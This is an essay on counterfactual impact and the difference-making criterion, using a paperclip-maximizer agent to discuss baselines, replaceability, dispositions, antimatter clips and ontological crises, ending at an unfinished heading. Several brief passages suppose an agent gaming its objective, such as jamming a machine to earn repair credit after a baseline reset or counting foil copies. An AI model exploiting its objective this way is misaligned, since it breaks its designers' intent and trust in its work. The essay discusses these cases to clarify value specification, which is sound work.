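# Counterfactual impact as a test of which outcomes an agent should care about

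## What it means for an action to make a difference

The counterfactual impact of an action is the difference between how the world turns out if an agent takes the action and how it would have turned out if the agent had done something else, usually nothing. Philanthropists and career advisers use the idea to judge where money or a career would do the most good. Some writers go further and hold the *difference-making criterion*, which says that an agent should pursue, or even care about, only outcomes that its actions make a difference to. On one reading this criterion is close to a truism, but that does not establish the other readings, which make contestable claims about what has value.

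A simple example of an agent is the "expected paperclip maximizer", which contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, define as an agent that, given two actions, always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. We need a *membership test*, a condition that decides whether an object is an instance of what the agent values, to tell which objects count as paperclips for this agent. To find out which paperclips its choices can affect, we have to compare actions.

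Whether something is a paperclip and whether an action makes a difference to the number of paperclips are easy to confuse, because the answers to both questions tend to contain the word "would". A natural test for being a paperclip is whether the object would hold a few sheets of paper if someone slid it over them. A clip can pass that test without ever meeting a sheet of paper, just as a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. (An antimatter paperclip, which could not hold ordinary paper, is a harder case.) When we compare actions, we ask instead whether there would be fewer clips if the agent had acted otherwise. An object can satisfy either condition without the other. For example, a steel clip in a vault on a distant planet is a paperclip that nothing the agent does will affect, while a straight piece of wire on the agent's workbench is entirely within its power but is not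 a paperclip.

### Outcomes, values and baselines

The vocabulary comes mostly from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An *outcome* is everything about how the world turns out that a value function can take into account. A *value function*, V, gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an outcome results from an act together with a state, which is something outside the agent's control. This framework doesn't limit the outcome to the part of the world that the act changes, so the outcome includes the clip in the distant vault as well as the clips on the bench.

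An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will have, so it judges the action by its *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability given the action. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. Decision theorists agree on this arithmetic but disagree about what "given the action" means, and in particular about whether only causal influence counts.

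Something has *final value* for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it is useful for getting something else. For the paperclip agent, clips have final value, while wire and electricity have instrumental value. The usual way to find final value is to keep asking why a thing is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. The explanations eventually have to end with something that is simply good.

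A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would happen, or would have happened, under a condition that may not hold. Despite the name, the condition can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who reasons that if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he is showing now, and concludes that Jones did swallow arsenic. It also describes a puzzle about background facts that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match is dry and that there is oxygen in the room. It cannot assume every actual fact, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. It is surprisingly difficult to give a general rule for deciding which facts to hold fixed.

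The last term is the *baseline*, the alternative with which an action's result is compared. With it in hand, the difference that an action makes is a subtraction:

**difference made by a = V(outcome if a) − V(outcome if baseline b)**

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, take "doing nothing" as the baseline. They assume for the sake of argument that the phrase is clear enough, though this is not obvious. A night guard who sleeps through his shift does nothing in one sense, but he also departs from what everyone expected of him. Designers who write a baseline into a machine's objective have to define it precisely.

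Because the formula subtracts, V has to carry more information than a ranking. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination might think Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff, or barely better than Amsterdam. The order is the same either way. To capture the gaps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, the numbers must form an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, on which the unit and the zero point are arbitrary but the relative sizes of the gaps are not. Replacing V with kV + c, for any positive k, therefore changes nothing of substance. In the difference made, the constant c cancels:

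(kV(outcome if a) + c) − (kV(outcome if b) + c) = k × (difference made by a)

So an outcome has no absolute value on such a scale, but a difference of zero always means that the action and the baseline are equally good. For an agent that only counts clips, V can be the number of clips.

### A factory with and without the agent

Suppose a factory would make 80 clips without the agent and 100 with it. The agent makes a difference of 100 − 80 = 20 clips. If the factory would have hired a replacement who added 15 clips, the baseline without the agent rises to 95, and the difference falls to 5.

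The agent does the same work in both versions, but the background facts differ. The baseline is 80 if the agent's place stays empty and the rest of the factory's staffing is unchanged, and 95 if the employer can respond to the vacancy. If the employer would have hired someone, 95 is the right baseline and 20 overstates the agent's contribution.

A worker makes less of a difference to the extent that somebody else would have done the job anyway, an idea known as *replaceability*. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applies it to Sophie, a graduate who could work for a charity in the developing world or take a lucrative job and donate most of her pay. As a charity worker she might save ten lives a week. But charity jobs are competitive, and if the next candidate would have saved nine, Sophie makes a difference of one life a week. The person who would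 otherwise take the lucrative job would probably give little to charity, so nearly all the good Sophie's donations do counts as a difference.

The argument is sound within limits, but it is easy to overuse. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, promoted it early on and later apologised for sometimes presenting it too simply. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* argues that replaceability shows only that a worker's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. The employer may not find anyone else, the best candidate may be far better than the next, and a displaced candidate goes on to do something else.

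The factory example can include these complications. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the employer finds no replacement. The expected baseline is then 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89 clips, and the expected difference is 11. Or suppose the employer would certainly have hired the replacement, but because the agent has the job, the replacement goes to a second factory and adds 12 clips that nobody else would have made. The agent's difference is now 5 + 12 = 17, close to the naive figure. MacAskill says that real cases can be considerably more complex than Sophie's, and it seems to me that the complications can matter more than the original correction.

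An action can also make a negative difference while the agent appears to be doing good. In 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a bystander pushes paramedics aside and revives an accident victim with CPR, but permanently damages his spine. The bystander saved a life himself, yet he left the victim worse off, because the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery. Greaves and colleagues call this kind of hands-on contribution "direct causal impact" and distinguish it from difference-making in the "outcome-comparison" sense, which the formula measures.

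Nobody observes the baseline, but researchers can sometimes approximate it with a control group. Scared Straight, an American programme that aimed to keep children out of crime, looked like a success because participants' crime rates fell, until a comparison showed that the rates of children outside the programme had fallen faster. A single career or donation has no control group. The EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning* warns that much uncertainty about what would have happened often remains even after the action is over.

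### Three strengths of the criterion

"Only care about what you can make a difference to" could mean at least three things:

1. **Effort:** spend effort only where it changes something.
2. **Scope:** give no value to anything that your actions cannot affect.
3. **Difference:** value the difference you make, and not the outcome.

The effort version is about how an agent should pursue its goals. An agent that wants as many clips as possible should not spend an afternoon on a machine that will run just as well without its help, since it could use that time to produce clips somewhere else. Almost any value function supports this advice, provided that effort has some downside or could be put to another use. Following the advice also doesn't change the agent's values. If fire destroys a clip factory on the far side of the galaxy, the agent has no reason to act, but it can still regard the world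 as worse than it was.

On the scope version, the fire does not matter at all. That is a claim about final value, and it fits poorly with a traditional test proposed by the philosopher G. E. Moore. To find out whether something is good in itself, we imagine it existing quite alone and ask whether we would still judge its existence to be good. A paperclip alone in the universe has no agent to affect it, so on the scope version it is worth nothing to anyone. This does not make the scope version incoherent. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) lists several philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, who hold that a thing can be valuable for its own sake partly because of its relations to other things. A defender of the scope version could say that being within the agent's reach is such a relation, but that claim needs its own argument, which the harm of wasted afternoons does not provide.

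The difference version disagrees with the scope version about a warehouse of 100 clips that the agent could melt down but that will be safe if it does nothing. The scope version allows the agent to value these clips because they are within its power. But leaving them alone makes zero difference relative to doing nothing, so an agent that values only the difference it makes values this warehouse no more than an empty one.

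Greaves and colleagues give a less comfortable example. Jon hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town and can join the rescue with almost no sacrifice. If the landslide is severe, his help will save six additional people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, his help will save two and one will still die. Jon hopes that it is severe because he would then save more people, even though 14 would die instead of one. Greaves and colleagues argue that such a preference could not be purely benevolent, and I find it hard to disagree.

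They also point out that Jon's preference does no damage in this case, since he has no control over how severe the landslide is. Whichever disaster he faces, he should help, and valuing his own difference leads him to help. The formula shows why. Within a single choice, every available action is measured against the same baseline, so for any two actions a₁ and a₂

(difference made by a₁) − (difference made by a₂) = V(outcome if a₁) − V(outcome if a₂)

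and the ranking by difference is the same as the ranking by outcome. This holds when the agent knows what its actions will lead to, and also when it is uncertain but simply maximises expected value. It does not carry over to comparisons between situations with different baselines, such as the mild and the severe landslide.

An argument for one version may therefore fail to support another, and can even count against it. In its piece on counterfactuals, 80,000 Hours recommends the effort version, which is to think about what would have happened anyway. Its reason is that what matters is getting more good done, not who does it. Anyone who accepts this reason has to reject the difference version.

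### What a designer has to settle

Both questions about the paperclip agent become practical once somebody has to build one. *Value specification* is the task of stating an objective precisely enough that an artificial agent pursues what its designers intend. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Arun describes the paperclip maximizer as a famous thought experiment about poorly specified artificial intelligence. A capable system whose only objective is to make as many paperclips as possible might use everything within reach to make them, without hating humanity.

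Unless the designer specifies how to compare actions, it is unclear whether the agent in the factory should score 100, for all the clips that exist, or 20, for the clips it added. A score of 20 also requires a baseline, and an agent can easily exploit a careless choice. For example, if the objective resets the baseline every morning and scores only what the agent adds during the day, the agent can jam a machine overnight and earn credit for repairing it after the reset.

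Correctly measuring the difference an agent makes does not help if the objective counts the wrong objects. If anything shaped like a paperclip counts as one, the agent can fill a warehouse with foil copies that crumple when used, and it will still have increased the number of objects that count. Requiring that a paperclip be able to hold paper excludes the foil copies, but the designer must then specify what kind of paper and under what conditions.

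## The antimatter paperclip and what counts as a paperclip

Suppose somebody bends antimatter wire into the shape of an ordinary paperclip. Antimatter particles have the same mass as their ordinary counterparts but the opposite charge. When a particle meets its antiparticle, the two annihilate and release their mass as energy. Physicists have made antihydrogen atoms but nothing close to a wire. As far as they can tell, an anti-iron wire would be as shiny and springy as an iron one, so nobody could identify the antimatter clip by looking at it.

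There is a short argument that this object is not a paperclip:

1. A paperclip is something that would hold a few sheets of paper together if somebody slid it over them.
2. If somebody slid the antimatter clip over a few sheets of paper, it would annihilate on contact instead of holding them.
3. So the antimatter clip is not a paperclip.

The physics behind the second step is not in doubt. A one-gram clip that annihilated completely would take one gram of ordinary matter with it, and by E = mc² the two grams would release

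0.002 kg × (3.0 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴ J

That is about 43 kilotons of TNT, roughly twice the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. A sheet of A4 paper weighs about five grams, which is more than enough matter to annihilate the clip. In practice, the air would start to react with the clip before the paper arrived, and the explosion would scatter some of the clip before it could annihilate, but the clip still could not hold paper.

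Any weakness in the argument must therefore be in the first step. The argument needs only half of that step, that nothing is a paperclip unless it would hold paper. The other half, that anything that would hold paper is a paperclip, is false, because a bulldog clip or a clothes peg would also hold a few sheets together.

### Clippy's definitions

The LessWrong account Clippy, whose author plays a paperclip maximizer, began as a joke but led to a surprisingly careful attempt to define a paperclip. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes the character as a maximizer that has not become superintelligent and is trying to talk to humans. It traces the thought experiment to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Other users kept asking Clippy awkward questions, and the answers show where a definition is hard to apply, though role-play is not evidence of how a real machine would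 behave.

In March 2010 Clippy was puzzling over paperclip designs that lack the familiar shape, and reported two criteria so far. A paperclip must be able to hold some number of sheets of standard-thickness paper without permanently altering them, except for creases. The radius of the curve at every internal bend must also be more than half the clip's minimum width. Clippy reached these criteria by looking for the shortest rule that could have produced its existing preferences, then changing those preferences as little as possible to cover the new cases.

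Another user asked whether it would matter if there were no paper for the clips to hold. Clippy answered that paper mattered only for judging a clip's quality, and would be redundant if equipment could predict whether a clip was suitable without fastening any. In a later comment, Clippy added that bizarre clips had to be able to hold sheets together "(counterfactually)".

Clippy was not entirely comfortable with this, because it could not think of a simple rule that would favour large numbers of paperclips without also favouring their use. It began to suspect, with some distaste, that part of the universe should be paper. That would follow if the value lay in holding paper, but not if the agent gives final value to objects that would hold paper if there were any, just as someone can collect corkscrews without owning any wine.

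The character's FAQ in *User:Clippy* defines a paperclip more compactly, as a metal wire with three inward bends that can fasten several standard sheets of paper at an edge without damaging them. Devices too small or too weak to do this do not count, so the agent cannot turn a fixed mass of metal into infinitely many paperclips.

It still matters how much paper a clip has to hold. In *ethical dilemmas for paperclip maximizers*, a discussion thread, someone asked Clippy whether it would rather make N clips from a given amount of metal or N + 1 smaller ones. Clippy replied that the required number of sheets was complicated but certainly less than ten, and that the tolerance around the standard width of paper was fuzzy too. Suppose a clip needs one gram of metal to hold nine sheets but only 0.4 grams to hold three. A tonne of metal then makes a million clips if each must hold nine sheets, and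 2.5 million if each must hold three.

Clippy also cares what a paperclip is made of. In another exchange, a user asked about plastic objects shaped to hold many sheets together, and Clippy replied that if it's plastic, it's not a paperclip. When asked what was special about metal, Clippy said the answer was too long to explain briefly. Plastic clips hold paper well, so the ability to hold paper is at most one requirement among several.

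One requirement is enough for the antimatter argument, because an object that fails it is not a paperclip. But the ruling on plastic also raises the question of whether the anti-iron in the antimatter clip is a metal. Anti-iron would conduct electricity and bend like a metal, so it would count as one if metals are defined by such behaviour, but not if they must be made of ordinary protons and electrons.

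### Which paper, and in what surroundings?

The antimatter clip would hold antimatter paper, as long as there was no ordinary air in the room. A steel clip would explode on contact with that paper, just as the antimatter clip would with ordinary paper. So if "paper" includes antimatter paper, the antimatter clip does hold some paper, and the argument fails.

The obvious reply is that "paper" means paper made of ordinary matter. This restriction is reasonable if the designers want paperclips for offices on Earth, and Clippy's reference to standard sheets probably implies it. But it has the odd consequence that if an antimatter galaxy had offices, the clips used there would not be paperclips, even if they did everything that steel clips do on Earth.

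Alternatively, a designer could count as a paperclip anything that can hold paper made of the same kind of matter. A British plug does not fit a French socket, but it is still a plug. On this view the antimatter clip is a paperclip, even though it would destroy ordinary documents. Ordinary usage does not settle the choice between these definitions, because the people who gave the word its meaning never had to sort steel clips from antimatter ones, so the choice depends on what the clips are wanted for.

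Whether a steel clip can hold paper also depends on its surroundings. It could not do so inside a blast furnace, because the paper would burn first, yet nobody would say that a clip stops being a paperclip when it falls towards the furnace. The test therefore needs standard conditions, for example that somebody brings the clip into a room with ordinary air at an ordinary temperature and slides it over ordinary paper. A steel clip from a sealed vault on another planet passes this test, while the antimatter clip begins to annihilate as soon as the air reaches it. The argument needs this result, but the result depends on which conditions the designer chooses as standard, since the steel clip would fail under conditions suited to antimatter.

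### Dispositions that disappear when tested

The ability to hold paper, like fragility, is a *disposition*, a property that consists in how a thing would respond to some stimulus. On the simplest account of dispositions, the *conditional analysis*, an object is disposed to give response R to stimulus S if and only if it would give R if S occurred. The first step of the antimatter argument relies on something like this, with sliding the clip over paper as S and holding the paper as R.

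In 1994, the philosopher C. B. Martin published a well-known counterexample to the conditional analysis, on which a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it to a conductor that touched it. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and instantly makes the wire live. The untouched wire is dead, yet current would flow if a conductor touched it. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead on contact, so that no current would flow even though the wire was live until then.

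Both versions apply to paperclips. Suppose a machine stands next to a steel clip and would straighten it as soon as paper came near. The clip would not hold paper if somebody tried it, but it still seems to be a paperclip. Now suppose a million straight wires share one fast machine that would bend any of them into a clip as soon as paper came near it. Each wire would hold paper if tested on its own. An agent scored by the simple conditional could build that one machine, leave the wires straight, and get credit for a million paperclips.

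David Lewis proposed a repair in his 1997 paper *Finkish Dispositions*. His idea was that a disposition rests on some *intrinsic* property of the object, meaning one that does not depend on what is around it. Slightly simplified, his analysis is:

**x is disposed to give R to S if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if S occurred and x kept B for long enough, S and B together would cause x to give R.**

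This resolves both machine cases. The threatened steel clip has a suitable B, its shape and stiffness, and would hold the paper if it kept them. The straight wires have no suitable B, because the ability to make a clip belongs to the machine next to them.

Lewis's analysis has less clear implications for the antimatter clip, which has the same shape and stiffness as the steel clip. If it could keep them while touching the paper, perhaps it would hold the sheets. This suggests that it has the disposition and that annihilation merely removes that disposition, like Martin's device. But Lewis's full definition also requires that B include everything intrinsic to the object that helps to cause the response. Someone could argue that shape and stiffness are not enough, and that a clip also has to be made of something that survives contact with paper.

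The machine that threatens the steel clip is outside it, and the clip would hold paper if somebody took the machine away, but the antimatter clip destroys itself because of what it is made of. Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition can have an intrinsic fink of this kind. Sungho Choi has argued that it cannot, while Randolph Clarke argued in 2008 that nobody had made a good case for ruling it out. Choi's answer is more useful for deciding what a paperclip maximizer should count. No change to the surroundings would let the antimatter clip hold ordinary paper, so a designer who wants that ability has no reason to say the clip has it.

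Lewis's repair does not solve every problem. Alexander Bird pointed out in 1998 that a poison is still poisonous when the person who swallows it promptly takes an antidote. Supposing that the poison keeps its intrinsic properties does not help here, because the antidote leaves them unchanged and interrupts the process by which the poison would kill. Similarly, a steel clip might slide off a stack of greasy paper without losing its shape or stiffness. The antimatter clip cannot be defended this way, because annihilation does destroy its shape and stiffness. But even the repaired test has to exclude interference, which is another reason to specify standard conditions.

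### Function as capacity and function as history

We could instead define a paperclip by its function. In his 1975 paper *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins explained a thing's function by its contribution to a larger system. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function in the circulatory system because it helps explain how that system moves nutrients around the body, and the noise does not. Similarly, a paperclip's function in an office is to hold sheets together, which helps keep documents in order.

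On this account, a thing's function depends on the system it is part of. The antimatter clip has the function of holding paper in an antimatter office but not in an ordinary one. The account also fits awkwardly with Clippy's hoarding. Clippy moves its paperclips to a "safe zone" where, it says, nothing will unbend them. They can still hold paper there, but they no longer contribute to any office.

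Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) defines function by history instead. Roughly, a thing's proper function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why there are copies of them, so a malformed heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Manufacturers kept copying some paperclip designs and dropped others, partly because the successful designs held paper well, so a clip that comes off the production line too mangled to hold paper still has the function of holding it.

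If somebody made the antimatter clip by copying a steel one, it arguably inherited the steel clip's function and is a paperclip, though one that cannot perform that function. If a piece of antimatter fell into the same shape by chance, it has no such history and is not a paperclip, even if people made of antimatter could use it as one. A steel wire that a rockfall bent into the same shape would not be a paperclip either.

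The historical account may be a good explanation of why a broken thing still belongs to its kind. But it would be a very bad scoring rule for a maximizer, because even foil copies that crumple when used would count as paperclips, simply because they were copied from earlier ones. Clippy's FAQ avoids this by requiring that a paperclip be able to fasten paper.

Elsewhere, though, design and use matter again. When asked in *All of Clippy's Comments + Replies* what an "anti-paperclip" is, Clippy defined it as anything that is not a paperclip or that opposes the making of more paperclips. The examples include clips deliberately designed to unbend and a clip used to short-circuit a paperclip factory.

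The short-circuiting clip might hold paper as well as any other. It differs only in its effect on how many other clips there will be, and an agent that counts clips already takes that effect into account when it compares actions. If putting the clip into the wiring stops the factory from making 500 clips, the agent counts those 500 against the action and still counts the clip itself as one. An antimatter clip is also still a paperclip, even though it could annihilate its own mass of steel clips in a warehouse and should therefore be kept out.

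### Similarity to ordinary paperclips

A designer who gives up on defining a paperclip might use examples instead. One proposal, from a discussion of how hard it would be to build a paperclip maximizer, is to sample a million paperclips from different manufacturers and have a computer find the 10,000 that are most similar to each other. Anything then counts as a paperclip if, along every dimension the computer analyses, it is more similar to one of those 10,000 than another member of the set is. The proposer thought this would be very easy and require no human values.

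Another contributor replied by applying the same procedure to people. If we sampled a million people, kept the 10,000 who were most alike, and used them to decide who else was a person, we would wrongly exclude a great many people. The proposer answered that the procedure was only meant to find a subset of the things we call paperclips, and that missing some did not matter. This is a fair defence of the procedure for paperclips, but with it the proposer concedes much of the objection, because the view that it is harmless to overlook an unusual paperclip and terrible to overlook an unusual person is itself a human value.

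Choosing the dimensions also requires human judgement. A staple is a thin piece of shaped metal that holds sheets of paper together. A one-pound model of a paperclip has the right shape and could keep papers together as a paperweight. To exclude both, somebody has to decide that size and piercing the paper matter, while the colour of the wire does not. Nelson Goodman, in his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argued more generally that calling two things similar conveys little until somebody specifies in what respects.

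The antimatter clip is a particularly bad case for this method. It could fall in the middle of the sample in length, weight, curvature, colour and stiffness. It differs in the charge of its nuclei and electrons, but every clip in the sample is the same in that respect, so the clustering program cannot learn from them that charge is relevant. A better camera would not help either, because antimatter seems to absorb light at the same frequencies as matter. In 2018 physicists at CERN measured one of these frequencies for antihydrogen, and it matched hydrogen's to about two parts in a trillion.

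Writing out a recipe is also harder than it looks. A contributor to the same discussion suggested taking 10 centimetres of wire, one millimetre thick, made from 99.8 per cent iron and 0.2 per cent carbon, and bending three half-centimetre stretches of it into half-circles, all in the same direction, to form an inward spiral. These instructions, followed exactly, do not produce a flat paperclip. Half-circles of equal length have equal radii, so the second bend brings the wire back onto its first leg. Most people would correct the mistake without noticing, because they already know how a paperclip should look, but a machine with only the recipe could not correct it. Even a corrected recipe would not specify whether "iron" includes anti-iron.

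### When the agent's model of physics changes

A definition can work well for years and then fail because the agent learns something. Peter de Blanc described this problem in his 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses *ontology* to mean an agent's model of what the world contains and what states it can be in. Designers may state an agent's goal in terms of that model. If the agent later replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to resolve this *ontological crisis* before it can plan how to achieve its goal.

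Suppose an engineer in 1900 builds an agent to make clips out of iron. The engineer knows of only one kind of iron, and in the agent's model every iron wire of the right shape would hold paper. In 1932 Carl Anderson discovers the positron, the electron's antiparticle, and the agent eventually learns that there could be anti-iron too. "Iron" in its goal might now mean only ordinary iron, or it might mean both. The agent's past observations fit both meanings, since all the iron it has come across was ordinary, and the engineer didn't specify either one because they didn't know anti-iron was possible.

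This is a mild case, because the new physics still allows for wires. The problem is more serious if the agent's old model consisted of solid objects and the new one consists only of quantum fields. Nothing in the new model is labeled "wire", so an agent that looked for the label might conclude that paperclips had never existed.

De Blanc's suggestion was to translate between the models. The agent looks for a way to match new states with old ones so that the two models respond as similarly as possible to the same actions. It then values each new state according to the old states that correspond to it. In symbols, with φ(s′ | s) as the weight that the translation gives to old state s′ when the new state is s,

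**V_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × V_old(s′)**

where the sum runs over the old states. De Blanc worked with small models that have finitely many states, and he offered the method as a possible approach rather than a finished solution.

Suppose the antimatter clip behaves like an ordinary clip in most of the situations the agent considers and like a bomb in the rest, so the translation gives a weight of 0.9 to "clip" and 0.1 to "bomb". If a clip is worth 1 and a bomb is worth 0, then 1,000 antimatter clips are worth as much as 900 steel ones, but they should be worth nothing to anyone who wants to hold ordinary paper together. This happens because the translation is based on overall behaviour, and what happens when the clip touches paper is only a small part of that. To give that part more weight, the agent would need to know why its designers wanted paperclips.

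Many machines would probably apply whatever test for paperclips their builders gave them, just as an autopilot follows its builders' criterion for an optimal flight path. An ambiguous goal therefore need not make a machine hesitant or harmless. But the machine's test may give an answer that its designers would have rejected. And if the test takes "amount of iron" as an input and the new model has no such quantity, the test may not give any answer until somebody, or the agent itself, revises it.

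We also can't assume that an agent will keep its definition of a paperclip fixed because it wants to protect its goal. LessWrong Wiki gives the standard argument that a paperclip maximizer would not change its goal, since a changed goal would lead to fewer paperclips. But the agent can reason this way only if it can count paperclips under its current model, and an ontological crisis prevents that. The user Clippy leaves a similar gap in claiming that a maximizer would not tamper with its sensors because it discounts readings that depart from the true state of the world. Another user asked how the maximizer defines that true state. It can do so only through a model, which may change.

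### Membership and difference

All these disputes are about which objects the agent should count. Let M(x) be 1 if object x passes the membership test and 0 otherwise. For an agent that only counts paperclips, the value of an outcome is the sum of M(x) over all the objects in it, and the difference an action makes is that sum minus the sum under the baseline. M includes the condition about paper, while the condition about the agent's action determines which two outcomes to compare, so a designer can change either condition without changing the other.

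For example, the LessWrong Wiki describes the original maximizer as wanting as many paperclips as possible in its collection. Buying 100 clips from a shop makes a difference of 100 if M requires a clip to be in the collection, but no difference if M has no such requirement and the shop does not restock. The agent's action and its power over the clips are the same in both cases.

Suppose an agent with an antimatter workshop makes 1,000 antimatter clips and 20 steel ones, none of which would have existed without it. If M counts only clips that can hold ordinary paper, the agent has made a difference of 20 paperclips. If M counts any clip that can hold paper made of the same kind of matter, the difference is 1,020. In both cases the agent caused the 1,000 antimatter clips to exist, so a lack of influence over them cannot be the reason to exclude them. The antimatter argument therefore does not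 support the difference-making criterion. An argument for disregarding a steel clip in a distant vault, which would hold ordinary paper as well as any other, must start from the agent's inability to affect it.

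## The argument for ignoring what an agent cannot change

The paperclip agent cannot affect the steel clips in a vault on a distant planet, and there is a simple argument that it can therefore ignore them when it decides what to do:

1. An agent's values serve to guide its choices.
2. Whatever no available action affects adds the same amount of value to every option.
3. Adding the same amount to every option leaves their ranking unchanged.
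4. So the agent can leave out whatever no available action affects.

This argument is about deliberation and doesn't show that the clips in the vault are worthless, which the scope version of the difference-making criterion requires. To reach that conclusion, we would have to assume that values serve *only* to guide choices. Even the argument about deliberation has a gap, because whether the unaffected parts of the world add the same amount to every option depends on the value function.

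### When the background cancels

Divide each outcome into x, the part that the agent's actions affect, and u, the rest. A value function is *separable* if it adds up the values of the two parts:

**V(x, u) = f(x) + g(u)**

Here g(u) is the *background value*. Suppose one action leads to x₁ and another to x₂. The difference between them is

[f(x₁) + g(u)] − [f(x₂) + g(u)] = f(x₁) − f(x₂)

and the background value has disappeared. If the agent can make either 20 clips or 15, and the vault holds a million, the totals are 1,000,020 and 1,000,015, which are still 5 apart. Unlike the constant c in a change of scale, which also cancels but is only an arbitrary choice of zero point, g(u) stands for a million real clips.

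The argument also works when the agent is uncertain about the background. If the vault is equally likely to be empty or to hold a million clips, it adds 500,000 to the expected value of every option. It doesn't even matter if the contents of the vault are correlated with the results of the agent's work, for example because one solar storm could damage both, since the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. However, the expected background value must be finite, and the probabilities for the background must be the same whichever action the agent takes. (Some decision theorists think an action can change those probabilities without causing anything, for instance when the keeper of the vault is a copy of the agent.)

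Under this argument, an agent may still need to know facts it cannot change. The walker with the umbrella cannot control the rain but needs the forecast, because getting wet is part of x. Similarly, the paperclip agent cannot change the melting point of steel but should know it. Only the final value of the unaffected part cancels, so any information about how the agent's actions will turn out remains relevant.

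### A choice that depends on distant clips

Now suppose the agent values each additional clip less the more clips there already are, so that V is the square root of the total number of clips. It can have 100 clips for certain, or gamble on a 50 per cent chance of 250 clips and a 50 per cent chance of none.

| Clips elsewhere | 100 clips for certain | 50% chance of 250 clips | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
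| 0 | √100 = 10 | 0.5 × √250 ≈ 7.9 | Certain clips |
| 10,000 | √10,100 ≈ 100.50 | 0.5 × √10,250 + 0.5 × √10,000 ≈ 100.62 | Gamble |

The agent cannot affect the 10,000 clips, yet counting them reverses its choice. If it ignored them, it would take the 100 clips and choose wrongly by its own values.

The gamble produces more clips on average, 125 rather than 100. But with no clips elsewhere, the first 100 clips are worth 10 and the next 150 only 5.8, so the agent should secure the first 100. With 10,000 clips elsewhere, the first 100 are worth about 0.50 and the next 150 about 0.74, which is nearly in proportion to their number. The square-root curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so the agent should be almost neutral about risk. The agent should still take the certain option with 56 clips elsewhere, but it needs only 57 for the gamble to be the better choice.

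With the square root, the background matters only when there is risk. If the agent knows what each action will lead to, the ranking stays the same, because more clips always have a higher square root. Some curved value functions avoid the problem even under risk. If V = −e^(−cN), where N is the total number of clips and c is a positive constant, then n extra clips elsewhere multiply the value of every outcome by the same positive number, e^(−cn). A known number of distant clips therefore cannot change the ranking, even though the function is not additively separable. Separability is thus sufficient for the agent to ignore the background, but not necessary.

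### Average welfare and ancient Egypt

With some value functions, the background matters even without any risk. On *average utilitarianism*, an outcome is better if the people who ever live in it have higher average welfare. Suppose a couple is deciding whether to have a child whose lifetime welfare would be 50, and 99 other people ever live. If the others' average welfare is 40, the child raises the overall average to 40.1 and makes the world better. If it is 60, the child lowers the overall average to 59.9 and makes the world worse. In both cases, the child has the same life and doesn't affect anyone else's welfare.

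Most of the other people may be long dead. To decide whether to have a child, the couple would then need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, traces this *Egyptology objection* to a 1981 article by Jeff McMahan, although philosophers often credit it to Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. The objection also applies to maximin, the view that an outcome is as good as the life of its worst-off person. If the person with the worst life of all time died in ancient Egypt, nothing we do now can make the world better on this view.

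An egalitarian could reply that the goodness of the world depends partly on its overall pattern, and that ancient lives belong to that pattern as much as modern ones do. Someone who believes this has less reason to find the Egyptians irrelevant. But they still face Wilkinson's practical objection that we know very little about the remote past, and so cannot expect much guidance from a theory that makes our choices depend on it.

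Ancient facts can also matter without counting against a theory. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* mentions a Roman general who may have wanted people to light candles in his tomb. If welfare consists in the satisfaction of desires, whether it is good to light a candle there can depend on what he wanted. We cannot change his desire, but we can affect whether it is satisfied, so its satisfaction is not part of the background.

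Wilkinson turns the intuition about Egypt into a general principle. If outcome A is at least as good as outcome B, then adding the same unaffected events to both should leave A at least as good as B, and the reverse should hold too. This principle is stronger than it looks. Suppose that welfare is all that matters, that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, and that a world with one person is better if that person is better off. Given a wide enough range of possible outcomes, these assumptions and the principle together imply that the value of a combined outcome is the sum of the values of its parts. So anyone who accepts the assumptions and wants to ignore unaffected lives in every comparison has to accept an additive theory like the one in the derivation above.

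### Background uncertainty and extreme gambles

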